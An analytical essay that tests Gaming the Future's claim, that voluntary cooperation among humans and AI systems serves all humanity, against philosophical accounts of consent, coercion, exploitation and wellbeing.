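# Can voluntary cooperation among humans and machines be relied on to serve the wellbeing of all humanity?

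## The claim and the five premises behind it

Voluntary cooperation is any dealing that each party could have refused, such as buying bread, taking a job, joining a club or writing a paper together. Since at least the eighteenth century, economists and political philosophers have argued that a society tends to serve its members well when they deal with one another mainly in this way, even if they disagree about what is worth having and have no benevolent ruler. Some writers on artificial intelligence extend the argument to machines. They argue that if AI systems could achieve their goals only by offering people something in return, nobody would have to settle which values are right and build them into one all-powerful computer.

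The fullest statement of this view is *Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, published it online chapter by chapter. The book's boldest claim, in the AI chapter *Welcome New Players*, is that civilisation is already a superintelligence aligned with human interests. "Superintelligence" usually means a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, and "aligned" means that it pursues what people want. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson apply both words to society as a whole. They consider it superintelligent because it combines the knowledge of billions of people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. They consider it aligned because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation, which leaves each party better off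 by its own standards.

The "superintelligence" half of the claim is easier to accept. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), a revised chapter of the book, borrows a test from the 1980s in which you put something in a box, pass problems in through a window, and offer rewards for solutions. A box of algae and fish solves very little, a clever person solves more, and an industrial civilisation solves vastly more. But the test measures how well the box serves whoever offers the rewards. It doesn't establish whose problems get solved, so the case for "aligned" depends entirely on the claim about voluntary dealing.

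The strength of that claim varies within the text. The overview of the updated edition, Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), presents it as a rule of thumb that voluntary interactions gradually move civilisation in directions that benefit without harming. In the AI chapter, the claim is that civilisation's interactions "steadily benefit without harming". A rule of thumb allows exceptions, but they would have to be very rare for voluntary cooperation to be relied on for the wellbeing of all humanity.

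### The Alice and Bob diagram

The core of the argument is a picture in the original version of the same chapter, Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*. Each point in the picture is a possible state of the world. Alice prefers points higher up, Bob prefers points further to the right, and a dot in the middle marks where they are now. The book gives no numbers, so the ones below are illustrative.

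| State | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Trade | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Favour | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Seizure | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Feud | 3 | 3 | 6 |

A diagonal line through the dot separates totals above 10 from totals below it. Trade, Favour and Seizure are all on the "positive-sum" side, and Seizure has the largest total in the table. But Bob loses 2 points under Seizure, so he will fight it. The authors therefore look for a Pareto improvement (they say "Pareto-preferred") rather than relying on the total. A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one party prefers and that leaves no one preferring the earlier state. Trade qualifies, and so does Favour, since Alice loses nothing by it, but Seizure does not. A related talk, Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, accordingly divides the positive-sum area into three regions, only one of which contains voluntary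 cooperation.

Requiring consent rules out fewer gains than it may seem to. If the points were money, Alice could carry out Seizure and give Bob 3 of the 7 points she gains. She would end up with 9 and he with 6, and he would agree. Similarly, according to a note in the paper, there is often a voluntary route to a Pareto-preferred world that force could bring about. Alice does have to compensate Bob, though, because it is still a Seizure if she could have paid him but didn't.

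The deeper reason for dropping the total, and the one that makes the idea attractive for AI, is that adding Alice's points to Bob's requires a common unit, which nobody has. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by ten leaves the order of his preferences unchanged, but Seizure now lowers the total from 55 to 42. Bob still prefers the present to Seizure under any such change of scale. Two humans are alike enough for rough comparisons. Between a person and a machine with a very different architecture, according to the paper, the diagonal line disappears, and all that may remain is each party's ranking of outcomes as revealed by its choices.

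A drawback of giving up comparison is that a state can be Pareto efficient, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible from it, and still be grim. If Alice and Bob share ten coins and each wants as many as possible, every division is Pareto efficient, including ten to nothing, because any change takes coins from someone. The starting point also matters. If they start at 5 and 5, they will consent only to states in which each has at least 5, but if they start at 1 and 30, they can consent to 1 and 300.

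Duettmann, Miller and Peterson admit that people will miss some of the improvements open to them. One cause is envy. Bob may turn down a deal that benefits him because Alice gains so much more. Envy may be too harsh a word, since refusing a lopsided offer can be shrewd if accepting it would give Bob a reputation for settling for very little. Another cause is distrust. In the book's example, an anonymous Alice promises Bob a gourd for 10 shekels. Bob foresees that she will have no reason to deliver once she has the money, so a deal they both want never happens. An escrow that holds the shekels until Alice proves delivery would solve this problem.

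Decades earlier, Miller and the engineer Eric Drexler had studied the same trap in *Comparative Ecology* (1988), which describes the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two free choosers end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Freedom to refuse therefore protects people from bad deals but does not by itself produce good ones. Cooperation does better when the game is repeated. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where games averaged 200 moves, the winning program cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Much of *Gaming the Future* is about devices (contracts, reputation, escrow) that make one-off dealings more like the repeated game.

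### From two people to billions

Carol and Dave live elsewhere and have never heard of Alice or Bob. If all four start at 5, their positions are 5, 5, 5, 5. Alice and Bob trade, and the positions become 7, 6, 5, 5. Carol and Dave then make their own trade, and the positions become 7, 6, 6, 8. All four are better off, and neither pair asked the other's permission. According to the paper, the real diagram has more than seven billion dimensions, and most dealings affect only a few of them. The paper calls this "voluntary independence", which includes the right not to cooperate. It answers the worry that improvement for everyone would require everyone's agreement. It also lets some arrangements go ahead while others are stuck, so that people can copy what works.

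Duettmann, Miller and Peterson argue that a civilisation built on voluntary interaction tends to move toward states that are better for everyone, much as plants grow toward light without planning to. They call this tendency paretotropism, and say that civilisation has no goals of its own. Miller and Drexler describe the mechanism as hill-climbing. Each trade is a step up, toward one of many possible states in which no mutually beneficial trade is left. Money and prices make many more of these trades possible than barter does. Because every step must go up, the process can stop at a state that is worse than others it might have reached. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson accept this, and their stated aim is to avoid the worst outcomes rather than reach the best.

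As evidence, they cite historical trends in poverty and violence. Around 1820, about nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day; by 2015, about one in ten did. The number in extreme poverty fell from 2 billion in the early 1980s to 735 million in 2015. They also cite estimates that violence caused anywhere from under 5% to about 60% of deaths in prehistoric and stateless societies, compared with 0.04% of deaths worldwide in 2007. The 2007 figure counts only international violence, so the comparison overstates the decline, and Duettmann's revision adds that the decline has been imperfect "especially more recently".

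The poverty figures show that life improved for a very large number of people, but they are weaker evidence for paretotropism. Public order, sanitation and schooling owe a good deal to taxes and compulsion as well as to trade, and the poverty rate can fall even if many people lose out.

### Why not build one AI with the right values?

The authors contrast their proposal with a plan they associate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is to build superintelligences that want good outcomes. They picture the result as a singleton, a single AI that dominates the world. They object partly because the mere prospect of a singleton would give rival powers a motive to attack first, and partly for reasons concerning values and knowledge.

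Philosophers have always disagreed about values, and the authors see little reason to expect that an answer that suits humans would also suit other kinds of minds. Goals also drift over time. Evolution favoured care for children because it spread genes, but parents now care about their children for the children's own sake. Machines under quite different pressures may come to want things that nobody can predict. A designer who tried to gather everyone's preferences into one program would face the same knowledge problem that defeated central planners. The authors take the US Constitution as their model. Its framers set officials with limited powers against one another, mainly to prevent tyranny, rather than looking for an ideal ruler. The authors write that such a framework never requires agreement about any one thing.

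So they would add AI systems to the existing order as participants, with boundaries that stop any of them from tampering with the others. As long as these systems pursue their goals in a voluntary world with many centres of power, "we need not worry about their goal structure". An AI that wants more resources is no threat if it can get them only by offering something others want.

The claim depends on the conditions that follow the words "as long as". The Foresight Institute chapter accepts that AI systems may one day outcompete people at everything, but argues that the systems could still gain from trading with people, through comparative advantage, if human "complexity contributes at all" to their goals. It also accepts that voluntarism can collapse if one entity grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. The proposal therefore replaces the hard problem of choosing the right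 values with another hard problem, which is keeping a set of background conditions in place.

### Smith, Hayek and the market inside the computer

Most parts of the argument are old. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* reprints the passage from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) in which Smith observes that people owe their dinner to these tradesmen's self-interest, not their benevolence. Smith's line about the invisible hand is more guarded than its reputation suggests. In the fuller extract that Landow gives, a person pursuing his own interest "frequently promotes" that of society.

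The argument about knowledge comes from Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) held that the facts an economy runs on are never all in one place, but are scattered among people who know a particular machine, a particular warehouse or a half-empty ship. Prices let these people coordinate without pooling what they know. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of it fails, the price rises and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them need to know why. *Gaming the Future* takes its picture of civilisation as a problem-solver largely from this argument. But Hayek was explaining how an economy uses knowledge, not whether everyone gains. The old users of tin now pay more or go without. Nobody has cheated them, yet they are worse off than before, so the adjustment that Hayek calls a marvel is not a Pareto improvement.

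Miller and Drexler applied the idea of markets to computing in three 1988 papers, which Agoric, a software company Miller co-founded, keeps online. One of them, *Markets and Computation*, proposes that programs buy processor time and storage from one another, with prices directing scarce resources to their most valued uses. Programmers had already learned to isolate each piece of software so that other software could not alter its contents, and Miller and Drexler saw this as a reinvention of property rights.

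Inside a computer, such rights can be unbreakable. *Comparative Ecology* compares theft by a program to travel faster than light. *Markets and Computation* adds that activity in a computer need not cause pollution or otherwise affect objects that have not consented to it. If a program cannot pay its rent, the system evicts it and reuses the memory, and Miller and Drexler say there is no moral case for securing the freedom or dignity of simple programs. These conditions made computation an unusually favorable setting for voluntary order, but none of them can be assumed among people.

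Duettmann credits the key ideas of "Paretotopia" to Miller's work with Drexler, who has since developed a sister version. Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, asks what would follow if humanity had a thousand times its present resources. A country with half of 100 units has 50. If the stock grows to 100,000, its half is 50,000, and fighting for the other half looks like a foolish risk. This argument about incentives works only if the parties see the abundance coming and expect a share of it. In his 2024 AI Prospects article, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler again makes the argument depend on people understanding the prospects in advance.

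### The five premises

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson do not set out their argument step by step. The reconstruction below is this report's, and they might well word parts of it differently.

1. Parties accept only what they prefer to making no deal, and they accept it freely.
2. What they accept makes them better off.
3. Their deals do not harm outsiders.
4. Everyone has something to offer, or else a tolerable outside option, meaning a bearable life without any deal.
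5. No one becomes able to take instead of trade.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, every deal raises the wellbeing of the people who make it. If premise 3 also holds, every deal is a Pareto improvement for the whole world, and since no single deal makes anyone worse off, no series of deals does either. Premise 4 ensures that everyone gets a share of the gains, or at least a decent life without them, and premise 5 ensures that force doesn't undo these results.

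The book says that humans "freely" consent. Without the word "freely", a mugging would count as voluntary cooperation, because the victim prefers losing a wallet to getting shot. For machines, the book requires only that they respond according to their "internal logic", which a frightened person handing over a wallet also does. People have long disputed how free a refusal has to be.

Without premise 2, people could get what they choose and still fare badly, like a gambler who bets the rent money. *Gaming the Future* largely avoids this difficulty by measuring benefit by each party's own standards, which it infers from their choices. This makes premise 2 true almost by definition. But if the question is about wellbeing, premise 2 is a factual claim about how well people choose, and it could be false.

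Premise 3 extends the argument from Alice and Bob to billions of people. Suppose their trade also leaves Carol one point worse off, so that the row reads 7, 6, 4, 5. Alice and Bob both consented, but the result is not a Pareto improvement. The authors say that most activities have no strong connection to most others, which is surely right, but a weak connection is enough to leave someone slightly worse off. Miller and Drexler concede in *Comparative Ecology* that rival producers harm one another even in an ideal market. Read strictly, then, premise 3 fails whenever a shop loses a customer to the shop next door. A looser reading, that people gain more from such changes over a lifetime than they lose, is easier to defend. But consent does not guarantee that net gain, so the looser reading needs its own evidence.

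The failure of premise 4 is the hardest to see, because no deal goes wrong. Suppose three people have wellbeing levels of 5, 5 and 1, and the third owns nothing and has no skill that the others want. The first two trade until the levels are 500, 500 and 1. Every trade was a Pareto improvement, but a third of the population gained nothing. If the two rich people then bid up the price of land or food, the third person's wellbeing starts to fall, much as Hayek's tin users lost out, and premises 3 and 4 fail together.

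As for premise 5, Alice gets 7 from Trade and 12 from Seizure. If she would lose little by seizing, Bob's safety depends on her restraint.

Because the claim covers all of humanity, one group with nothing to sell, or one actor strong enough to take what it wants, is a counterexample, whereas a claim about most people could survive some failure of each premise. Past conditions also supported several of the premises. Nearly every adult could do some work that others would pay for. Even the strongest rulers needed soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could be slow to comply. People were fairly good at reading one another, and the Foresight Institute chapter notes that much of civilisation's stability rests on humans' limited ability to fake their motives, a limit that artificial agents may not share. Capable machines could weaken all of these conditions at once, so two centuries of falling poverty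 are weaker evidence about the next fifty years than they would be if the participants were staying the same.

The authors mention humans and other animals as an existing case of more capable beings living alongside less capable ones. They attribute human atrocities against other animals to the lack of any voluntary framework between species, and they believe that people still have a chance to set up such a framework with the machines they make. Animals had little to offer that humans could not take, and they could not stop humans from taking it.

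## When an agreement counts as voluntary

A mugging plainly fails premise 1, but philosophers disagree about people who have only one bearable option but haven't been threatened. Suppose Erin has no savings and no land, and the only employer she can reach is a quarry that pays 6 an hour for dangerous work. If she turns the job down, she will go hungry. The owner tells her the truth about the work and makes no threats, and she signs. Premise 1 holds for her only if she signed freely.

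### Rights, power and acceptable alternatives

The philosopher Robert Nozick would say that she did. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that having few options makes a choice involuntary only if other people limited those options by acting in ways they had no right to. Limits set by nature don't make a choice involuntary, so someone who would rather fly unaided but has to walk still walks voluntarily.

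Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. Everyone ranks the other sex in the same order, from A to Z. The two As marry each other, so neither B can have their first choice and the Bs marry each other, and so on. The two Zs can then only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the twenty-five others. Nozick holds that they still marry voluntarily, because everyone above them was entitled to choose as they did. Similarly, he argues that a worker who must take a job or starve still takes it voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights.

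His best-known example extends this from single choices to whole economies. Nozick starts with whatever distribution of money the reader thinks is fair. A million people then watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, and each drops 25 cents into a box with his name on it. By the end of the season he has $250,000, more than anyone else. Nozick sees no injustice in the new distribution, because the fans were entitled to their quarters and people who stayed at home still have what they had before. He concludes that no favoured pattern of wealth can last unless someone continually interferes with what people do with their own money.

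In a footnote, Nozick raises the possibility that such a transfer changes the options of people who took no part in it. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen makes this possibility central to his reply in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). The law forbids slavery, so everyone has the right to work for nobody, but only some people have the means to use that right. Past market transactions have built up a structure that forces the rest to work for someone or other. Cohen can therefore grant that every fan gave freely and still deny that people who live with the accumulated results are free to refuse what the owners offer them. If four more quarries opened and offered the same terms, it would help Erin little, because she could choose among them but would still have to work for one.

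Nozick's definition also seems to imply, oddly, that a rightly imprisoned murderer stays in prison voluntarily, because the court acted within its rights. A defender could answer that Nozick was defining a term for a theory of justice rather than describing ordinary speech. But then calling Erin's choice voluntary means only that nobody wronged her, and we can't know that until we settle who was entitled to the land and the quarry.

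Half a century before Nozick, the legal scholar Robert Hale rejected the idea that Erin's predicament is a fact of nature. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force on owners. Hale pointed out that it also stops non-owners from peacefully using what others own. Property law forbids a penniless person to eat any of the food that exists, farm any field or run any machine unless the owner agrees. So the law makes her choose between hunger and a job, and each owner can lift the prohibition or keep it in force at will.

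Hale thought that each side of a bargain coerces the other. A slave owner feeds slaves, as he feeds horses, because hungry ones work badly. Wage earners can often get more than that minimum, either because their employer is generous or because he fears they will leave. Hale called this pressure on the employer coercion by the workers, and he said a shopkeeper likewise coerces a customer who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts. On his account, each person's income depends on how much pressure they can put on others and how much they can withstand. He insisted that calling something coercive does not condemn it.

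That insistence makes his argument weaker than many of his modern admirers want. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), observes that the law also protects people's control over their own bodies. By Hale's reasoning, someone who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. If coercion is everywhere, calling an arrangement coercive doesn't show that it is worth changing. Zwolinski accepts that property restricts people's options under threat of state force, but proposes that we judge how much each restriction matters. Competition and a safety net make a restriction matter less, since they give people more alternatives and protect their vital interests. His examples of coercion that should worry us include the company town, where one employer controls nearly all the jobs, and Erin more or less lives in one. Hale was right that law helps to create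 her predicament, but his argument alone doesn't show that her case is worse than the peanut buyer's.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti offers a test that does separate them. According to Iwao Hirose's review of her book *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* (2004), she counts a choice as forced if and only if the person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative. In *The Concept of Voluntariness* (2008), she specifies that "acceptable" refers to an objective standard of wellbeing, so a millionaire whose only alternative is a smaller yacht isn't forced, even if he finds that alternative unbearable. The lack of acceptable alternatives must also be the reason for the choice. If Erin loved quarrying and would take the job even with a fortune in the bank, her choice would be voluntary despite her lack of alternatives.

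Olsaretti uses this test to find the weak step in Nozick's reasoning. Suppose an employer offers a hazardous, badly paid job to someone who would otherwise starve. The employer acts within his rights, so he doesn't infringe the worker's. If freedom means being able to do what one has a right to do, then he doesn't make the worker unfree. Nozick needs to conclude from this that the worker acts voluntarily. Olsaretti replies that this doesn't follow, because a person can be free, in the sense that nobody has violated her rights, and still have no real choice.

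Anthony de Jasay, a libertarian critic of Olsaretti, objects in Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* that acceptability is a matter of degree, while Olsaretti needs a yes-or-no answer. If a decent life takes 10 units of income, it seems arbitrary that a fallback worth 9.9 makes a choice forced and one worth 10 makes it voluntary. This objection is fair for cases near the threshold, but it is less serious for Erin's case, since hunger is unacceptable on any plausible standard.

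The four views lead to different conclusions when Erin's circumstances change. In one variation, she has a garden that would feed her adequately. In another, the quarry's owner burned the garden down to make her desperate.

| View | No garden, hungry without the job | Garden feeds her | Owner burned the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Voluntary | Voluntary | Not voluntary |
| Cohen | Forced | Not forced | Forced |
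| Hale | Coerced | Coerced, but less | Coerced |
| Olsaretti | Not voluntary | Voluntary | Not voluntary |

Only Nozick's definition separates the first column from the last. Erin faces the same hunger, job and wage in both, and the only difference is whether someone wronged her beforehand. That difference matters a great deal for blame and compensation, but we can't tell from it how well her life will go, so Nozick's definition is a poor fit for a claim about wellbeing. Using it would make Premise 1 easier to satisfy but less informative.

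Olsaretti's definition fits the claim better, but it makes premise 1 much harder to satisfy. Under it, someone who lacks an acceptable fallback cannot voluntarily agree to work for food. Premise 1 then depends on part of premise 4, the requirement that people without much to offer have a tolerable outside option. According to Hirose, Olsaretti similarly concludes that libertarians who care about voluntary choice should support something like a guaranteed minimum for everyone rather than an unregulated market. Nozick would regard a minimum funded by taxes on earnings as a violation of rights, because he puts such taxes on a par with forced labour. Two people can therefore both favour "voluntary cooperation" and disagree about whether it permits a welfare state.

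None of this implies that the quarry should withdraw its offer. Erin is better off with the job, and a rule against such contracts would leave her hungry. If her choice is forced, the obvious remedy is to improve what happens to her when she says no.

### Consenting to an unfair price

A deal can also be objectionable without coercion. Suppose a drowning swimmer would pay up to 10,000 for a rescue, and the only boat owner nearby can provide it at a cost of 10. Whatever price they agree on, the swimmer gains 10,000 minus the price and the boat owner gains the price minus 10, so their gains add up to 9,990.

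| Price | Swimmer gains | Boat owner gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9,980 | 10 |
| 5,005 | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 9,890 |

The outcome in every row is a Pareto improvement on drowning. It is also Pareto efficient, as every division of Alice and Bob's ten coins was. The Pareto standard therefore gives no reason to prefer a price of 20 to a price of 9,900, although most people think there is a reason.

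If the boat owner had pushed the swimmer in, the demand for 9,900 would plainly be coercion. The case is less clear if the owner just happened to be passing. Hale imagined a driver who, in effect, demands a thousand dollars from a pedestrian in return for braking. Most people would call that a threat, although the driver is only declining to do something. Hale's explanation was that drivers have a duty to stop. By the same reasoning, whether charging 9,900 for a rescue looks like a threat or an offer depends on whether boat owners have a duty to rescue people.

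The price can be unfair either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, and this can happen in deals that leave both sides better off. In the seventeenth century, John Locke discussed a case similar to the rescue. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Yet he saw nothing wrong with selling corn at a high price in a town near famine, if that was the going price there and the buyers could afford it. He reasoned that merchants who could never charge more in good markets could not cover their losses in bad ones, and would stop sailing.

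The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in *Exploitation*, asked whether it is seriously wrong to exploit someone through a deal that both sides agree to and benefit from, and whether society may forbid it. Kuyumcuoğlu, in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, explains that Wertheimer judges each transaction separately and takes the competitive market price as his standard of fairness. If dozens of boats were competing for the swimmer's business, they would undercut each other until the price came close to the cost of 10. By this standard, the lone boat owner who asks 9,900 overcharges by nearly 9,890.

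The standard has some appeal because it removes the advantage of being the only boat in sight. But Kuyumcuoğlu reports an objection by the philosopher Ruth Sample, who calls it conservative and says Wertheimer doesn't explain why the market price should be the fair one. The standard also sets no fair price for goods that have no competitive market, such as the one piece a porcelain collector is missing. And because Wertheimer ignores how rich or poor the parties are apart from the deal, his verdict on Erin depends on what quarry workers earn where employers compete for them. Her wage of 6 is exploitative if they earn 15 but not if they earn 6, even though she is just as desperate in both cases. Competition can also push the wage used for comparison down.

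Karl Marx tied exploitation more closely to force. He argued that workers who own no tools or land must sell their labour for less than the value of what they produce, and so work part of each day for the employer without pay. Most economists have since abandoned the theory of value behind this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives reasons to doubt the link with force. An employer could still underpay workers whose basic needs are covered by a safety net, and a government that taxes workers to support sick people forcibly takes part of what they produce without obviously exploiting anyone. So exploitation and force can each occur without the other. Giving Erin an adequate garden would make her agreement voluntary but would not guarantee her a fair wage.

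Whether to ban unfair but beneficial deals depends on what the stronger party would do instead. If the law capped rescue fees at 100, a boat owner with costs of 10 would still set out, and the swimmer would gain at least 9,900. But if a storm raised the cost to 500, an owner who cared only about money would stay in port, and the swimmer would drown even though both would have accepted a price of 1,000. Locke's point about corn also applies here, since people may not keep boats ready without the prospect of high fees.

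### Refusing a deal that would leave you better off

The weaker party can sometimes get a better deal by refusing an offer. Economists study this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide ten tokens and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. If Alice proposes nine for herself and one for Bob, both gain if he accepts, but accepting could also give Bob a reputation for taking low offers.

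If Bob always accepts over twenty games with partners who know his record, he can expect to be offered one token each time and finish with 20. If he rejects the first three offers and his partners then start proposing even splits, he finishes with 85. He doesn't have to reject every low offer. If he accepts a nine-to-one split only half the time, Alice can expect 4.5 tokens from proposing it, less than the 5 she would get from an even split that he is sure to accept. The threat of rejection works only because Bob sometimes carries it out, and when he does, neither player gets any tokens.

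When a reader raised this objection to treating voluntary cooperation and Pareto improvement as the same thing, Duettmann agreed. She replied that upholding voluntary cooperation should be the overall strategy whether or not it leads to Pareto improvements, and that the improvements it often brings are a welcome extra. This seems the right answer for someone who values consent, but it weakens the case for voluntary cooperation, because much of its appeal was that it leads to states everyone prefers. If we should uphold it even where it doesn't, it needs some other justification. The Foresight Institute chapter contains one. When Alice and Bob each expect the other to use force, each has a motive to strike first, and a shared rule against force weakens that motive if both can count on it. But this is an argument for peace, which is compatible with a very uneven division of the tokens.

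People choosing freely can also miss improvements that all of them would prefer, even when nobody bargains hard. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* discusses a proof of this by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose there are four possible states of the world. Alice ranks them W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and Bob ranks them Y, Z, W, X. Alice has the right to decide between X and Y, and Bob has the right to decide between Z and W. Alice rules out Y, and Bob rules out W. That leaves X and Z. But both of them prefer W to X, and both prefer Y to Z, so in either case they would both rather be in a state that one of them ruled out. They might avoid this by making a contract, if each could trust the other to keep it. Nozick responded that rights limit which states society may choose among, rather than ranking them, and that any ranking comes afterwards. Duettmann's reply gives voluntary cooperation much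 the same priority that Nozick gives rights.

The ultimatum game makes refusal look more powerful than it usually is, because Bob loses only a token by saying no. The swimmer would lose everything by refusing, and if Erin holds out for 12 an hour, she goes without food while the quarry loses some output. The owner knows she will give in first. Refusing improves the terms mainly for people who can get by without the deal, which is a version of Hale's point about incomes.

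### What it means for a machine to agree

For machines, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson drop the word "freely" and require only a response that follows "internal logic". The Foresight Institute chapter compares this to object-oriented programming, a common way of writing software in which each part, called an object, controls access to its own data. For example, an object representing a bank account holds a balance and code for handling withdrawals. Another program can send a request to withdraw 50, but the account's own code determines whether the money goes out. The other program can't change the balance directly. Programmers call this encapsulation, and it is one model for the boundaries that the three writers want around AI systems.

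This standard is attractive because engineers can check whether it is met. They can find out whether one program altered another without first deciding whether either has free will or feelings. The standard rules out tampering, which would make up a large part of the force used between programs. It doesn't rule out threats, since a program that complies with a threat is also following its internal logic. A more serious problem is that the standard doesn't cover what happened before the deal, when somebody gave the machine that logic.

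Developers train an AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it until it responds in the ways they want. This changes the model's contents directly, which encapsulation later stops other programs from doing. Suppose a company trains a system to prefer any state in which it works for the company to any state in which it doesn't. The company then offers it endless work for nothing. The system accepts, nobody tampers with it during the negotiation, and the company gains. On the Alice and Bob diagram, this is a Pareto improvement, as is every other offer of work the company could make to it. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have raised a related worry about AI that people design to want to serve them. A system trained to agree has not consented in any sense that protects it, because its agreement shows only that the training worked.

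Humans don't choose their basic desires either. Evolution and upbringing gave Erin her appetite for food and company, and she can still consent to dinner. But neither evolution nor her parents shaped her in order to sell her a particular meal. If the quarry's owner gave her a drug that made her adore breaking rocks, then hired her for 1 an hour, few people would accept her enthusiasm as consent. Consent seems to depend on whether the party that gains from the agreement also produced the willingness to agree. Ordinary persuasion and advertising do this to a mild degree, so the line is blurry for people. For commercial AI, the line is often clear, because the company that trains a system is frequently the one that profits from its work.

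Philosophers wrote their definitions of voluntariness for humans, and these are hard to apply to machines. Nozick's depends on rights, so if a machine has none, nobody can wrong it and everything it does counts as voluntary. Olsaretti's depends on wellbeing, so if nothing can go well or badly for a machine, its alternatives are neither acceptable nor unacceptable. If a machine does have wellbeing, its alternatives matter a good deal, and a developer who retrains it each time it refuses leaves it no way to keep refusing.

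This affects people too, even if no machine ever has wellbeing. If agreeing means acting on one's internal logic, what a system will agree to depends on what its developers trained it to want. People therefore still have to worry about what AI systems want, which Duettmann, Miller and Peterson hoped a voluntary framework would make unnecessary. A system trained to accept its owner's terms and resist everyone else's would respect every boundary in the framework while shifting the gains from trade toward its owner.

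## Whether people are better off with what they choose

Suppose Erin gets a garden that feeds her, so she could now turn down the quarry job. She takes it anyway, because she wants to buy a house and expects to be happier in it. Two years later she has the house, a bad back and hardly any time for her friends. Nobody forced her or lied to her, so premise 1 holds. If something has gone wrong, the problem is with premise 2, that what people accept makes them better off.

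Duettmann passes over this premise quickly. The overview of *Gaming the Future* notes that people tend to consent only to moves they expect to benefit from, and its next sentence treats such moves as Pareto improvements. But people don't always get the benefits they expect, and how often they are disappointed depends partly on what counts as a benefit.

### Three theories of wellbeing

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. According to preference theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as health, friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

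A hedonist would conclude that the job made Erin worse off if the pain and loneliness outweigh the pleasure of the house. For a preference theorist, the answer depends on which preferences count. Erin wanted the house more than free evenings, and she got it, so she is better off by the preferences she acted on. If she would have refused the job had she known what it would do to her back, she is worse off by her informed preferences. An objective list theorist might think she is worse off even if she has no regrets, because health and friends matter more than a house.

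*Gaming the Future* measures benefit by the preferences people act on, but this version of the preference theory of wellbeing is hard to believe. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one with petrol, which he thinks is gin. If he drinks it, he gets what he chose, but nobody would say it did him good.

The other theories have their own problems. Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine for life if it could give them any experiences they liked. Many say they wouldn't, which suggests that they care about more than pleasant experiences. An objective list can imply that a contented person's life is going badly, and someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Since philosophers haven't settled on one theory, the strongest evidence against premise 2 is choices that turn out badly according to all of them.

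### Error, resignation and salesmanship

*Choose to Lose* (2017), by the economists Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor, describes a large American firm that let nearly 24,000 employees choose from 48 health insurance plans that differed only in their financial terms. Most employees chose a plan that would cost them more than another available plan, however healthy or ill they turned out to be. The extra cost came to 24% of their premiums. It is hard to think of a theory of wellbeing on which this was good for them.

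Errors like these can in principle be corrected, since someone who understood the options would choose differently. Preferences that people have adapted to hardship are harder to correct. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If wellbeing means getting what you want, keeping the fox from the grapes does it no harm. Elster distinguished the fox, whose wants changed without its noticing and only because the grapes were out of reach, from someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less, as a monk might.

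Amartya Sen cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows there were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in an Indian village without reliable clean water who had not thought of themselves as badly off. After a government programme showed them how others lived, they began demanding water, electricity and visits from a health worker. These women came to think that their earlier contentment was misleading, so nobody had to overrule them to find that out.

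Adaptation weakens premise 2 less than it first appears to. A woman who has resigned herself to a low wage is probably still better off with the job than without it. But she has lost the will to hold out for more, just as Bob would never reject a nine-to-one split if he had stopped imagining an even one. Adaptation is a bigger problem for measuring how well voluntary cooperation is working, because people who have given up on better terms will look satisfied with the terms they have.

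Sellers can also shape what people want. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue that competition itself makes this happen. They compare it to supermarket queues, where an unusually short queue soon fills up because shoppers are looking for the shortest one. If people have a weakness that someone could profit from, some firm will find it, and an honest competitor who declined to exploit it would leave the profit to someone else. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells an 880-calorie cinnamon roll and relies on the smell to draw in people walking past.

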